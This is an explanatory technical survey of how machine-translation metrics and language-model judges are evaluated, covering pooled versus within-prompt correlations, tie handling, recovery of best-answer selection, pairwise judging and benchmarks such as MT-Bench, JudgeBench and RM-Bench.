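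Some of this has little to do with translation. The speech segments averaged about 87 tokens (roughly, words) and the social media segments about 19. Penalties are summed, so a longer segment can accumulate more of them. The raters also compared the speech translations with an automatic transcript that contained mistakes, which put translators who had worked from the audio at a disadvantage. A program that only recognised long transcripts could therefore have predicted some of the human scores.

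The equation that splits a pooled correlation into between-prompt and within-prompt parts becomes very short for a metric like this, because all of the metric's variance lies between segments:

r = √b(H) × r(between)

As before, b(H) is the share of the human variance that lies between segments. If b(H) were 0.3, a between-segment correlation of 0.48 would produce a pooled correlation of 0.26. The equation also implies that no source-only metric can have a pooled correlation above √b(H), which is 0.71 when half of the human variance lies between segments.

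### Three ways to group the scores

Let h(i, j) and m(i, j) be the human and metric scores of system i's translation of segment j, with N systems and M segments. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, define three ways of calculating a correlation over individual translations:

No grouping: Corr of h(i, j) and m(i, j) over all N × M translations

By item: (1/M) × Σⱼ Corr of h(i, j) and m(i, j) over the N systems

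By system: (1/N) × Σᵢ Corr of h(i, j) and m(i, j) over the M segments

The pooled correlation, which is computed without grouping, depends almost entirely on comparisons between translations of different segments. In the WMT 2022 English–German data, only about 120,000 of the roughly 169 million pairs of translations (0.07%) were translations of the same segment. Grouping by system doesn't help, because every comparison is then between different segments and a source-only metric can still score well. Only grouping by segment removes the differences in difficulty.

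The choice changes which metric looks best. These are the 2022 English–German results for some of the 18 metrics, using a version of Kendall's τ that adjusts for ties, with ranks in brackets:

| Metric | No grouping | By item | By system |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | 0.361 (1) | 0.258 (5) | 0.357 (1) |
| GEMBA-GPT-4 | 0.347 (4) | 0.322 (1) | 0.338 (4) |
| MaTESe | 0.323 (6) | 0.281 (2) | 0.314 (6) |
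| COMETKiwi | 0.283 (8) | 0.181 (12) | 0.282 (8) |
| REUSE | 0.057 (17) | −0.074 (18) | 0.070 (17) |

REUSE has a weak positive correlation with human scores overall but tends to rank translations of the same segment in the wrong order, which is a small Simpson reversal in real data.

WMT has changed its grouping several times, using none in 2021 and all three in 2022. In 2024 the organisers grouped by item and dropped Pearson correlation, because people more often use metrics to rank systems, or to rank translations of one text, than to estimate an absolute score. The source-only and reference-only metrics shared last place in that year's official ranking, but the candidate-only metric still came 12th, ahead of BERTScore and BLEU.

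### Ties and tiny errors

Correlations within an item also have problems. Each one uses only as many data points as there are systems, usually fewer than 30, and Pearson correlation ignores the scale of the scores. Suppose all translations of a segment are perfect except one, which has a misplaced comma with a penalty of 0.1. The segment's correlation depends entirely on how the metric scores that one translation. It also counts as much in the average as the correlation for a segment where one translation is gibberish with a penalty of 25.

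If the human raters or the metric give every translation of a segment the same score, the correlation is undefined, and researchers usually leave that segment out of the average. In the 2022 English–German data, 53% of pairs of translations of the same segment had tied human scores, mostly because both were free of errors. MaTESe, which predicts individual errors and adds up their penalties, tied 72% of the pairs, and the language-model judge GEMBA-GPT-4 tied 70%. As a result, the table averages MaTESe's correlation over only 773 segments, compared with 1,133 for another metric, Metric-X. MaTESe's correlation of 0.281 is higher than Metric-X's 0.270, but on the same 773 segments Metric-X's is 0.296.

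A developer could exploit this by making a metric's scores coarser. When Deutsch and colleagues rounded Metric-X's scores into a few equal-width buckets, close scores became ties, difficult segments dropped out and the average correlation rose substantially. Counting undefined correlations as 0 would prevent this, but it would penalize a metric for correctly giving equally good translations the same score.

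Their solution is a pairwise accuracy that gives credit for ties:

accuracy = (pairs in the same order + pairs tied in both) / all pairs

For example, suppose people score six translations 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. A metric that gives them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1 gets 14 of the 15 pairs right, or 93%. A metric that gives them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 gets nine right, or 60%, because it misses all six ties. Three versions of Kendall's τ that WMT had used would give the second metric a perfect score, since they leave out pairs that people scored equally.

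Many metrics output long decimals, so they almost never produce an exact tie. Tie calibration corrects for this by treating two metric scores as tied if they differ by less than some threshold. The threshold chosen is the one that gives the metric its highest accuracy on the test data, and it may not carry over to other data. On Chinese–English, the best thresholds for 2021 and 2022 were very different, probably because ties were much rarer in 2021.

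The accuracy of a metric that always predicts a tie is the share of pairs that people scored equally. The source-only metric does this, and it got 0.429 on the 2024 English–German data and 0.680 on English–Spanish. The best metric on English–Spanish got 0.689, but that score alone doesn't show that it beat the source-only metric by just 0.009.

### Correlating differences within a segment

DiIanni and Deutsch propose a statistic that keeps the size of each difference but compares only translations of the same segment. For every pair of systems i and k and every segment j, they calculate

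metric difference = m(i, j) − m(k, j)

human difference = h(i, j) − h(k, j)

They include each pair in both orders, so it doesn't matter which system comes first. The pairwise difference correlation is the Pearson correlation between the two lists of differences, pooled over all segments.

A short proof justifies the pairwise difference correlation. Replacing a list of scores with all the differences between them doubles both the variances and the covariance, which leaves the Pearson correlation unchanged. A pooled correlation is therefore a correlation of differences, most of which are between translations of different texts. The new statistic drops the differences between texts and keeps those between translations of the same text. The same algebra, applied to each segment, shows that the pairwise difference correlation equals the within-prompt correlation Landesberg gets by subtracting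 each prompt's average, provided every segment has the same number of translations.

The pairwise difference correlation can differ greatly from the average of the correlations computed separately for each segment. Suppose two segments have four translations each. In the first, human raters give scores of 0, 0, 0 and −0.1, and the metric gives −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 and 0. In the second, both give 0, 0, 0 and −25. The separate correlations are −1 and 1, which average to 0. The pairwise difference correlation is above 0.999, because the 0.1-point differences from a comma mistake are tiny next to the 25-point differences from a gibberish translation.

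To compare the statistics, DiIanni and Deutsch corrupted the human scores in known ways and treated the result as a metric. They measured each statistic's drop as a share of its drop from perfect scores to random guesses. Random errors lowered the pooled and pairwise difference correlations least. When they added a different random amount to each segment's scores, only the pooled correlation changed. A bonus for one system also affected the pooled and pairwise difference correlations less than the alternatives. Being less sensitive to such a bias is not always an advantage, since the bias matters when a judge chooses between answers from different models. DiIanni and Deutsch would leave that problem to system-level statistics.

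However, a single extreme value hurt the pooled and pairwise difference correlations more than the others. Another of their experiments, which shows how serious this can be, used the raters' annotations to build ideal detectors that each find one type of error and ignore the rest.

| Scorer, English–German 2024 | Pairwise difference correlation | Accuracy with ties |
|---|---|---|
| XCOMET | 0.443 | 0.530 |
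| Finds only complete failures | 0.459 | 0.431 |
| Finds only punctuation errors | 0.038 | 0.526 |
| Source-only | 0 | 0.429 |

The raters marked only 39 translations as complete failures, with a penalty of 25 points each. A scorer that flagged those 39 and rated everything else as perfect would beat XCOMET, the best real metric, on the pairwise difference correlation. This is another case of range enhancement, caused by a few terrible translations instead of a few terrible systems. Accuracy with ties has the opposite weakness, giving a detector of punctuation errors nearly the same score as XCOMET, although most of those errors carry a penalty of only 0.1 points. DiIanni and Deutsch think outliers are the smaller problem, because researchers can find them by inspecting the data and cap extreme scores.

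They also argue that a good statistic should rank a second set of human ratings above any metric. On the WMT 2023 English–German data, the pairwise difference correlation ranked two further rounds of human ratings first and second, while accuracy with ties ranked them fifth and eighth. The pooled correlation also did fairly well, ranking them first and fourth. Human raters may not deserve first place, however, since Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025) found in *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?* that the leading metrics often rank level with them or higher.

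The results for the candidate-only metric are also mixed. Switching from accuracy with ties to the pairwise difference correlation lowered its rank from 6th to 16th on English–German and from 12th to 21st on Japanese–Chinese, but raised it from 10th to 7th on English–Spanish. DiIanni and Deutsch consider the Spanish result less reliable because so many of those translations had perfect scores.

Correlations of differences also matter when Gao, Sicilia and Shi rank metrics by the average share of human ratings they save. A source-only metric would save none, because the difference between its scores for any two systems is always zero.

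### When pooling is reasonable

The best evidence for pooled correlations is in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (2024). Gao, Hu and colleagues compared 12 ways of calculating a correlation, using 32 metrics and 30 datasets from tasks such as summarization, dialogue and translation. The pooled Pearson correlation was the best at finding statistically significant differences between metrics and gave the most stable rankings. When they split the inputs of a dataset into random halves, the two rankings of the metrics had an average Kendall's τ of 0.774. Grouping by item was almost as stable, at 0.768.

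Stability is a weak argument for using the statistic to decide which metric compares translations best. A statistic can be stable because it consistently measures the wrong thing, and how hard a text is to translate does not change from one half of the data to the other.

A better defence is that some tasks require comparing outputs across prompts. A translation agency that can check only a tenth of its output wants to know which translations are most likely to be bad, and the difficulty of the source text helps predict this. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025) found that a source-only sentinel was the best available predictor of difficulty, and used such predictors to pick out texts that modern systems translate badly. A pooled correlation is the right measure for the agency's task, but it doesn't show whether the metric adds anything to a prediction made from the source text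 alone.

### A prompt-only baseline

Developers can run the same check on an AI judge by giving it the prompt and the scoring instructions but no answer, and asking it to predict the score an answer would get. They then calculate the same statistic as for the judge that sees the answers and report it as a baseline. A pooled correlation of 0.50 is much less impressive if the prompt-only judge gets 0.45 than if it gets 0.05.

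The floor must be calculated separately for each statistic and dataset. On English–German, it was 0.262 for the pooled correlation, 0 for correlations within a segment, and 0.429 for accuracy with ties.

A judge can be useful even if its pooled correlation is below the floor. CometKiwi and BERTScore both had lower pooled correlations than the source-only metric, but they could to some extent tell better translations of a segment from worse ones, which the source-only metric cannot do at all. A judge above the floor may just be better at predicting difficulty, so the within-prompt correlation is needed in both cases to show whether the judge can compare answers.

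An answer-only judge, which receives the answer without the prompt, is a useful second baseline. Its score shows how well style and fluency alone predict the human ratings. Grouping by prompt does not remove this effect, because the candidate-only metric still had an average correlation of 0.298 within segments, higher than BERTScore's.

A prompted language model may be too weak a baseline. In *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty*, models trained to predict difficulty did significantly better than prompted ones, and the sentinels were trained on years of human ratings. A developer with enough rated data could train a small model to predict scores from prompts alone and test it on held-out prompts.

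## A judge that picks the best of four answers

Unlike a prompt-only baseline, most real judges have some ability to choose between answers, and Landesberg measured how much of that ability a pooled correlation captures. The study uses 5,000 prompts, each with four candidate answers, from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous language models and vote on their answers. The judge, which Landesberg names as GPT-5, scored each answer from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared these scores with stored reference scores for the same answers.

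The candidates appear to come from an earlier project, *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025). Llama 3.3 70B wrote three answers to each prompt, two of them under identical instructions, and the larger Llama 3.1 405B wrote a fourth. Landesberg left a fifth, deliberately unhelpful answer out of the main analysis.

The pooled correlation between the judge's scores and the reference scores was 0.47, and the within-prompt correlation was 0.27. Top-1 accuracy, the share of prompts on which the judge picks the best answer, was 31.6%, compared with about 25% for a random choice. This treats a near miss and a terrible choice as the same mistake, so Landesberg also reports recovery, the share of the possible gain over random choice that the judge achieves:

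recovery = (judge's choice − random choice) / (best answer − random choice)

Each term is an average reference score over all prompts. Recovery is 0% for a judge that chooses at random and 100% for one that always picks the best answer. This judge's recovery was 21.0%. Other figures in the paper imply average scores of about 76 for a random choice, 78 for the judge's choice and 85 for the best answer.

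### Where the 0.47 comes from

Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. By the equation that splits a pooled correlation into two parts, the within-prompt part is

√(0.26 × 0.19) × 0.27 = 0.06

The remaining 0.41, about seven-eighths of the total, comes from differences between prompts and cannot help anyone choose among answers to the same prompt. If nothing else changed, the pooled correlation would still be 0.41 with a within-prompt correlation of zero, and would rise to only 0.63 with a perfect one.

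The within-prompt correlation is a much better guide to recovery. Suppose that, for each prompt, the judge's scores and the reference scores both follow a standard bell curve and have a correlation of ρ. An answer with a judge score of s then has an expected reference score of ρs. If the highest of several scores averages m, the judge's choices have an average reference score of ρm, while the best answers average m. A random choice averages 0, so recovery equals ρ, however many candidates there are. This predicts a recovery of 27% here. Landesberg attributes the shortfall to ties and other ways real scores depart from the bell curve.

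The gap between the two correlations depends on the material. Landesberg repeated the analysis on 512 mathematics prompts whose answers were either correct or incorrect. Only 30% of the reference variance lay between those prompts, and the correlations were closer, at 0.38 pooled and 0.30 within prompts. Recovery was 30%.

### Adding a bad answer

When Landesberg put the unhelpful answers back in, the pooled correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82. This is range enhancement, since the judge was no better at comparing the original four answers. Among pairs the judge scored differently, it ranked 67.6% correctly when both answers came from the original four and 98.2% when one was the unhelpful answer, or 88.2% overall.

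Ties made this increase larger. Five answers form ten pairs, of which six are close and four include the bad answer. The judge tied about two-thirds of the close pairs, and the accuracy figure leaves out ties, so only about two close pairs per prompt remained alongside the four that include the bad answer. The weighted average accuracy, (2 × 67.6 + 4 × 98.2) / 6, is 88.0%, almost exactly what Landesberg reports.

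Recovery is also affected. It rose from 21.0% to 67.2% because a random choice now sometimes picks the bad answer, so avoiding that answer counts as a gain. A rough calculation shows that this is enough to explain the rise. In a public sample from the earlier project, reanalysed by Sood (2026) in *From Scores to Signs*, the unhelpful answers scored about 65 points below ordinary ones. Adding one of them to each prompt would lower the average random choice from 76 to about 63. A judge that always avoided it, and otherwise chose as before, would have a recovery of (78 − 63) / (85 − 63), or 68%.

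### Ties

The judge gave the same score to both answers in about 67% of pairs. If ties are broken at random, the judge picks the better of two answers only about 56% of the time. On a subset of 500 prompts, at least two answers tied for the top score 99% of the time.

Landesberg found that the judge used only about 20 different values on a scale from 0 to 100. Using so few values would do little harm by itself. In a simulation with a better judge, rounding its scores to 20 values lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%, while rounding to five lowered it to 40.8%. But the real scores were probably bunched together. In Sood's sample, 61% of the judge's scores were exactly 85.

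*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) treats a tie as the correct verdict when two answers have the same substance, and as lost resolution when one is moderately better. Sood found that the judge tied 12 of 14 pairs in which the same model had written both answers under the same instructions, but only 2 of 20 pairs with an unhelpful answer. Sood considers the ties useful for showing which comparisons are close. They are less useful to someone who has to pick one answer, since two answers from the same model can still differ in quality.

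A judge that calls every comparison a tie would pass any test on identical answers, so passing one is weak evidence that a judge is useful. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) reports a study of 102 cases in which judging passed every check on cloned answers but missed both strict thresholds for usefulness.

One way to break ties is to score each answer several times and average the results. With five scores per answer, ties for first place fell from 99% to 29% of prompts, but accuracy rose by only three percentage points. Much of the variation that averaging added to the scores was apparently noise. Scoring every answer once, and rescoring only the top two when they were close, gave 87% of the improvement with 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

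### Asking which answer is better

Instead of scoring each answer separately (pointwise judging), the judge can read two answers together and say which is better (pairwise judging). Landesberg compared the two methods on the same pairs of answers, and recovery rose from 21.1% with pointwise scores to 61.2% with pairwise verdicts. With two candidates, recovery is 2p − 1, where p is the judge's accuracy with each pair weighted by its quality gap. The judge's weighted accuracy therefore rose from about 61% to 81%.

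*PersEvalBench* (2026), which tests whether judges can recognise appropriate use of a user's personal history, found a similar difference. On 403 pairs, pairwise judging picked the right answer 89.0% of the time. Pointwise scores from 1 to 5 put the right answer ahead in 63.0% of pairs, tied in 35.9%, and put the wrong answer ahead in only about 1%. Breaking the ties at random would have raised pointwise accuracy to about 81%, so the advantage of pairwise judging for choosing an answer was about 8 percentage points rather than 26.

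Judges often favour the first or second answer in a pair because of its position. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) concludes that pairwise questions are more reliable than rubric scores, but it measured a bias of about 8.6 percentage points when the order was unbalanced. That is larger than the median improvement of 7.0 points claimed in 53 published comparisons. Showing each pair in both orders balances this bias but doubles the number of calls.

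Forcing a judge to choose can also produce a winner where there is no real difference. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges' pointwise scores for sets of answers differed by an average of 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10, neither significant. The same judges still picked winners in pairwise comparisons, and their choices often changed when the question was repeated. Allowing ties brings back the original problem. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) tested pairwise judgments of search results and found tie rates from about 24% to over 45%, with more ties on harder comparisons.

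### From two candidates to four

Landesberg's improvement did not carry over to a stricter test with four candidates. There the judge either scored the four answers separately or compared all six possible pairs. A third version used only four of the comparisons, to keep the number of tokens (the units of text for which users pay) about the same as for separate scores. These are the recovery rates:

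| Judge | Prompts | Separate scores | Six comparisons | Four comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 73.2% |

Comparing all six pairs used more than twice as many tokens as separate scoring and led to worse choices. Landesberg concludes that pairwise judging helps only when the individual comparisons are accurate enough. The samples are small, though, and four comparisons oddly did better than six with both judges. An earlier analysis reported 51.3% recovery for pairwise judging with four candidates, but only about one prompt in 5,000 had all six comparisons.

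Choosing among several answers is harder than comparing two, whatever the method. If a judge has a 90% chance of ranking the best answer above each of three rivals, and the three comparisons are independent, it ranks that answer first only about 73% of the time. In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), which tested judges on the work of AI research agents, judges were less accurate at identifying a verified solution when it appeared with four to seven flawed alternatives than when it appeared with one. The drop was largest when judges compared long records of the agents' work.

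In *When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026), a judge chose one of four answers from the same model to each of 30 questions. It chose a correct answer on three questions (10.0%), compared with four (13.3%) for always taking the first answer and six (20.0%) for a majority vote. These counts are small, so they are weak evidence that the judge was worse than no judge. The comparison still shows why a validation study should test simple alternatives alongside the judge.

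### Recalibration and second opinions

Developers often calibrate a judge on a small labelled sample by fitting a curve that converts its scores into expected human scores. Von Däniken and colleagues used such a curve for XCOMET. Calibration works well for estimating averages. Landesberg and Narayan found that it reduced the error in estimates of a system's average quality by about 72%.

Calibration with a single rising curve cannot improve a choice among answers. If the curve converts 70 to 60 and 80 to 75, the answer that scored 80 is still ahead, and two answers that both scored 80 are still tied. A curve with flat stretches can create new ties. Across five judges, this kind of calibration raised the pooled correlation by an average of 23% but lowered recovery by 0.3 percentage points.

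A correction can change the order of the answers if it uses something besides the judge's score. When Landesberg added answer length, recovery rose by 2.6 points on average, but accuracy on pairs with different scores fell by 3.7 points. This suggests that length was breaking ties but did not predict quality well.

Another possible remedy is to send doubtful cases to a better judge. The gap between the top two scores was nearly always zero, so a small gap could not show which prompts were doubtful. Landesberg had more success asking the judge for a range that should contain the true score with 95% confidence. Sending the quarter of prompts with the widest ranges to the reference scorer captured 26% of the gain that an ideal selection of prompts would have achieved, compared with 5% when prompts were selected by the gap.

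### Five judges compared

Landesberg also tested five judges on a shared sample of 500 prompts:

| Judge | Pooled correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Ties | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 24.8% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 59.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 57.8% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55.2% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 60.7% | 18.6% |

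The pooled correlation is higher than the within-prompt correlation for every judge. But it ranks the five judges in the same order as recovery does, while the within-prompt correlation swaps Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1-mini. A developer who used the pooled correlation only to choose among these five would have chosen correctly. The pooled correlation is a poor guide to how much a judge will help, though. Gemini 2.5 Flash has four-fifths the pooled correlation of Claude Sonnet 4 but only half the recovery.

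These rankings need not agree. Landesberg proves that any pooled correlation between 0 and 1 is compatible with any recovery from 0% to 100%, because the between-prompt and within-prompt parts can vary separately. Each judge in the table was probably either good at both parts or bad at both.

### Who supplied the reference labels

Landesberg describes the reference scores as proxies for true quality and does not establish that people supplied them. In the earlier project, Landesberg and Narayan used GPT-5's scores as the reference labels and the much cheaper GPT-4.1-nano as the judge. The later study names the same version of GPT-5 as its judge and reports a temperature of 0, which controls randomness. Landesberg and Narayan had written that the temperature setting was not available for that model.

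The main study may have used the same judge and labels as the earlier project, which would help explain some of its results. GPT-5's recovery was 79.8% in the 40-prompt test, far above the main study's 21.0%. When Landesberg tested GPT-4.1-nano against labels from GPT-5.2, the correlations were 0.49 pooled and 0.29 within prompts, close to the main study's 0.47 and 0.27. This is only an inference, but if it is right, the main study measures how well one model predicts another's scores, and GPT-5.2 may lead the table partly because it resembles the model that produced the labels.

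The division of the 0.47 into two parts is valid whoever supplied the labels, but human ratings might divide differently. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) reports that differences between prompts account for 26% of the variance in HelpSteer's human ratings and close to zero in HelpSteer2's, compared with 81% in Landesberg's data. Each HelpSteer answer had a single rater, whose random errors add to the variance within prompts and so lower the between-prompt share. Even so, differences between prompts could inflate a pooled correlation much less in data like these.

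No one seems to have replicated the main study with human ratings. Landesberg did run a smaller test on 300 HelpSteer2 prompts with two answers each. In that test, the judge's within-prompt correlation was 0.62 and its recovery was 49.5%.

Developers usually draw all the candidates from one model, while Landesberg's came from several configurations. A pilot study with four answers per prompt from Llama 3.3 70B gave a pooled correlation of 0.70 but a recovery of only 2.2%. It covered 24 prompts, and its reference labels came from GPT-5.2. The low recovery is consistent with answers from a single model being harder to tell apart, but the figure is very uncertain.

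### Using the judge to train a model

Landesberg did not train any models and offers the implications for training only as an analogy. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) did train small language models, using GRPO. In this method, the model writes several answers to a question and learns from how each answer's reward compares with the others. If all the answers get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question.

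Researchers compared judges that marked each rubric criterion true or false with judges that rated it from 0 to 10. The ratings produced fewer tied rewards in all eight settings, and models trained with them scored higher in 10 of 16 comparisons. With the stronger of the two judges, GPT-OSS-20B, they scored higher in seven of eight, even though the ratings matched the majority verdict of three larger models less often than the true-or-false marks did. Reducing ties may therefore be worth some loss of accuracy. But many of the differences were small, and another language model graded the final results, so it is unclear whether people would see the same improvement.

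### Choosing across prompts

Developers who filter training data compare answers across prompts, so the between-prompt signal is useful to them, as it is to the translation agency looking for its worst output. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this on 378 HelpSteer prompts with four answers each. Human annotators had rated the answers for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Six reward models each selected the top 30% of the whole pool. Their selections averaged 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection and 3.73 for the best possible one, so the models achieved 41% to 56% of the possible improvement over random selection.

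They then removed much of the between-prompt signal by subtracting from each score the reward model's average score for other, separately generated answers to the same prompt. This cannot change which of four answers to a prompt scores highest, but it lowered the average rating of the selected answers for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The original scores had partly reflected that some prompts had better answers than others.

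The same trade-off appeared when they trained their own reward models. Leaving each prompt's average rating out of the training objective slightly improved accuracy on pairs of answers to the same prompt, from 75.3% to 76.1% for the larger model. Common reward-model benchmarks measure this kind of accuracy. But the answers that the version trained without those averages selected from the whole pool were rated 0.12 points lower on average.

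## Easy and hard comparisons in benchmarks for judges and reward models

Landesberg's judge ordered 98% of pairs correctly when one answer was deliberately unhelpful, and 68% when neither was. On a benchmark that contains both kinds of pair, a judge's headline score is a weighted average:

overall accuracy = w × easy accuracy + (1 − w) × hard accuracy

Here w is the share of easy pairs, which depends on how the benchmark's designers chose the items. A judge with these accuracies scores 95% when there are nine easy pairs for every hard one, and 83% when there are equal numbers of each. The nine-to-one mix would also hide a complete failure on hard pairs, since the same judge would still score 93.2% if it guessed on all of them.

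Two judges tested on different mixes can come out in the wrong order:

| | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | Share of easy pairs in its test | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 95% | 70% | 30% | 77.5% |
| Judge B | 90% | 60% | 90% | 87% |

Judge A is better on both easy and hard pairs, yet B's total is 9.5 points higher, which is another Simpson reversal. If both judges had faced the average of the two mixes, 60% easy, A would have led by 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 points. But B's test had 60 percentage points more easy pairs, and the judges score 27.5 points higher on easy pairs on average. This gives B an advantage of 0.6 × 27.5 = 16.5 points, which exceeds A's 7 points by 9.5.

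### Ties and close pairs in MT-Bench

MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, helped popularize the use of language models as judges. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) collected answers from six models and asked GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, to compare the answers. They reported that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

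That figure covers only comparisons in which both sides picked a winner. GPT-4 saw each pair in both orders, and if its two verdicts conflicted, the study counted them as a tie. These are the results for the first turn, with the number of votes in brackets:

| | With ties | Without ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 66% (1,343) | 85% (859) |
| Two people | 63% (721) | 81% (479) |
| Two random judges | 33% | 50% |

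Leaving out ties removes more than a third of the comparisons. The counts imply that GPT-4 and people agreed on only about a third of the removed comparisons, meaning both called a tie. With ties included, GPT-4 agrees with people 66% of the time, and people agree with each other 63% of the time, so the study's main conclusion still holds. But the 85% agreement without ties is weak evidence of how the judge handles close pairs.

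Zheng and colleagues also broke down agreement by the difference in win rate between the two models being compared. With ties excluded, agreement rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for the most uneven pairs. The six models ranged from LLaMA-13B, which had no chat training, to GPT-4 itself, so many of the comparisons were easy. A developer comparing two versions of one model should expect agreement closer to 70%.

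Two smaller tests in the same study used harder material. When GPT-3.5 wrote both answers to a question, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both answer orders only 65% of the time. On ten maths questions, each tried in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. The number fell to 3 of 20 when GPT-4 had a reference solution to compare with.

### An audit of 21 judges

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench, collecting about 541,000 judgments in March and April 2026. On MT-Bench, every judge's kappa was 34 to 41 points below its raw agreement with people. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a raw agreement of 84.9% and a kappa of 0.51.

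Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement, but chance can explain only a small part of it. From the definition of kappa, with p for observed and c for chance agreement,

p − κ = (1 − p) × c / (1 − c)

MT-Bench allows three verdicts: the first answer is better, the second is better, or they tie. If all three are equally common, chance agreement c is 1/3, and an agreement of 84.9% should give a kappa of 0.77, a drop of only 7.5 points.

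Ties probably explain most of the rest of the gap. The raw agreement excludes comparisons that people called ties, while the kappa appears to include them. With chance agreement c at 1/3, a kappa of 0.51 corresponds to about 67% agreement over all comparisons, almost the same as the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 with ties included. So the gap in the audit largely reflects the difference between clear and close comparisons.

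The judges' rankings also changed from one benchmark to another. These are the kappas of some of the 21, with ranks in brackets:

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.511 (1) | 0.841 (2) | 0.898 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.489 (2) | 0.875 (1) | 0.879 (4) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.486 (3) | 0.545 (13) | 0.826 (12) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.465 (5) | 0.283 (20) | 0.769 (17) |
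| GPT-4o | 0.451 (8) | 0.309 (18) | 0.745 (18) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.430 (17) | 0.715 (5) | 0.834 (10) |

The abstract gives the largest shift as 14 places, although Llama 3.3 70B drops 15 in the full results. Some of this movement is noise. All 21 judges have kappas between 0.376 and 0.511 on MT-Bench, and with 2,391 comparisons each kappa has a standard error of roughly 0.015, so the middle ranks mean very little. People agree with each other on only 63% of MT-Bench comparisons, which limits how far a better judge can score above the rest. On JudgeBench, where the labels are objectively right or wrong, the kappas range from 0.271 to 0.875.

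The harder benchmark also affected strong and weak judges differently. When the two answers swapped places, Llama 3.3 70B changed its verdict on 8% of MT-Bench pairs and 25% of JudgeBench pairs, while Claude Opus 4.6 went from 4% to 2%. A judge can also be consistent and still favor one position. Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent judge on repeated MT-Bench comparisons, with a reliability of 0.992, but it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time.

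The audit switched off or limited the reasoning that several of the newer models normally do before answering, so it may understate how well those models judge difficult questions.

### JudgeBench and answers from the same model

In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built hard pairs of answers from exam, puzzle, maths and programming questions with checkable answers. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and a program marked the answers. A smaller model then checked that the answers marked wrong were not just badly formatted. Tan and colleagues kept the questions that GPT-4o had sometimes answered correctly and sometimes incorrectly, and paired a right answer with a wrong one. Both answers come from the same model, so a judge gets little help from differences in style.

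GPT-4o scored 56.6% as a judge of these 350 pairs. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as an error, so a judge that flipped a coin each time would be right on only 25% of pairs. GPT-4o's score is further above chance than Tan and colleagues suggest when they describe it as slightly better than random guessing.

Comparing the two studies shows how much the rule matters. In the audit, which used a single verdict per pair, GPT-4o-mini scored 67.6% and reversed its verdict on 38% of pairs when the order changed. One of the two verdicts on each reversed pair is right, so requiring both to be right should lower its score by 19 points, to 48.6%, which is close to the 50.0% that Tan and colleagues reported.

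The rule also complicates their comparison with reward models. A reward model scores each answer separately, so the order of the answers cannot change its choice, and it would get 50% by guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the best reward model both scored 64.3%, but the reward model's score was much closer to its guessing level.

The benchmark is no longer hard for the best judges. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 80.9% in Tan and colleagues' tests. In the 2026 audit, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 96%, although those scores were based on single verdicts.

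Difficulty also depends on which model wrote the answers. Tan and colleagues made a second set of 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, and Claude's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 56.6% to 53.9%. The method selects questions at the edge of the writer's ability, so the pairs are hardest when the same model judges them.

Even so, questions that are harder to answer are not always harder to judge. GPT-4o solved more of the coding questions than the maths questions (73.8% against 58.9%) but judged fewer of the coding pairs correctly (59.5% against 75.0%). A judge's overall score therefore also depends on the mix of subjects. The o3-mini judge got every coding pair right but only 67.5% of the knowledge pairs, which make up 44% of the benchmark. Weighting the four subjects equally would raise its score from 80.9% to 86.2%.

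### RM-Bench and misleading style

In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) made comparisons hard by giving the wrong answer the more attractive style. They began with about 1,300 pairs of right and wrong answers on chat, code, maths and safety. For chat, they had GPT-4o insert factual errors into correct answers. For code and maths, they sampled GPT-4o repeatedly until it produced both a right and a wrong solution.

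GPT-4o then rewrote each answer so that it existed in three styles: short text, detailed plain text, and detailed text with headings and lists. Pairing every style of the right answer with every style of the wrong one gives nine comparisons. The right answer has the richer style in the three easy comparisons, the styles match in the three normal ones, and the wrong answer has the richer style in the three hard ones.

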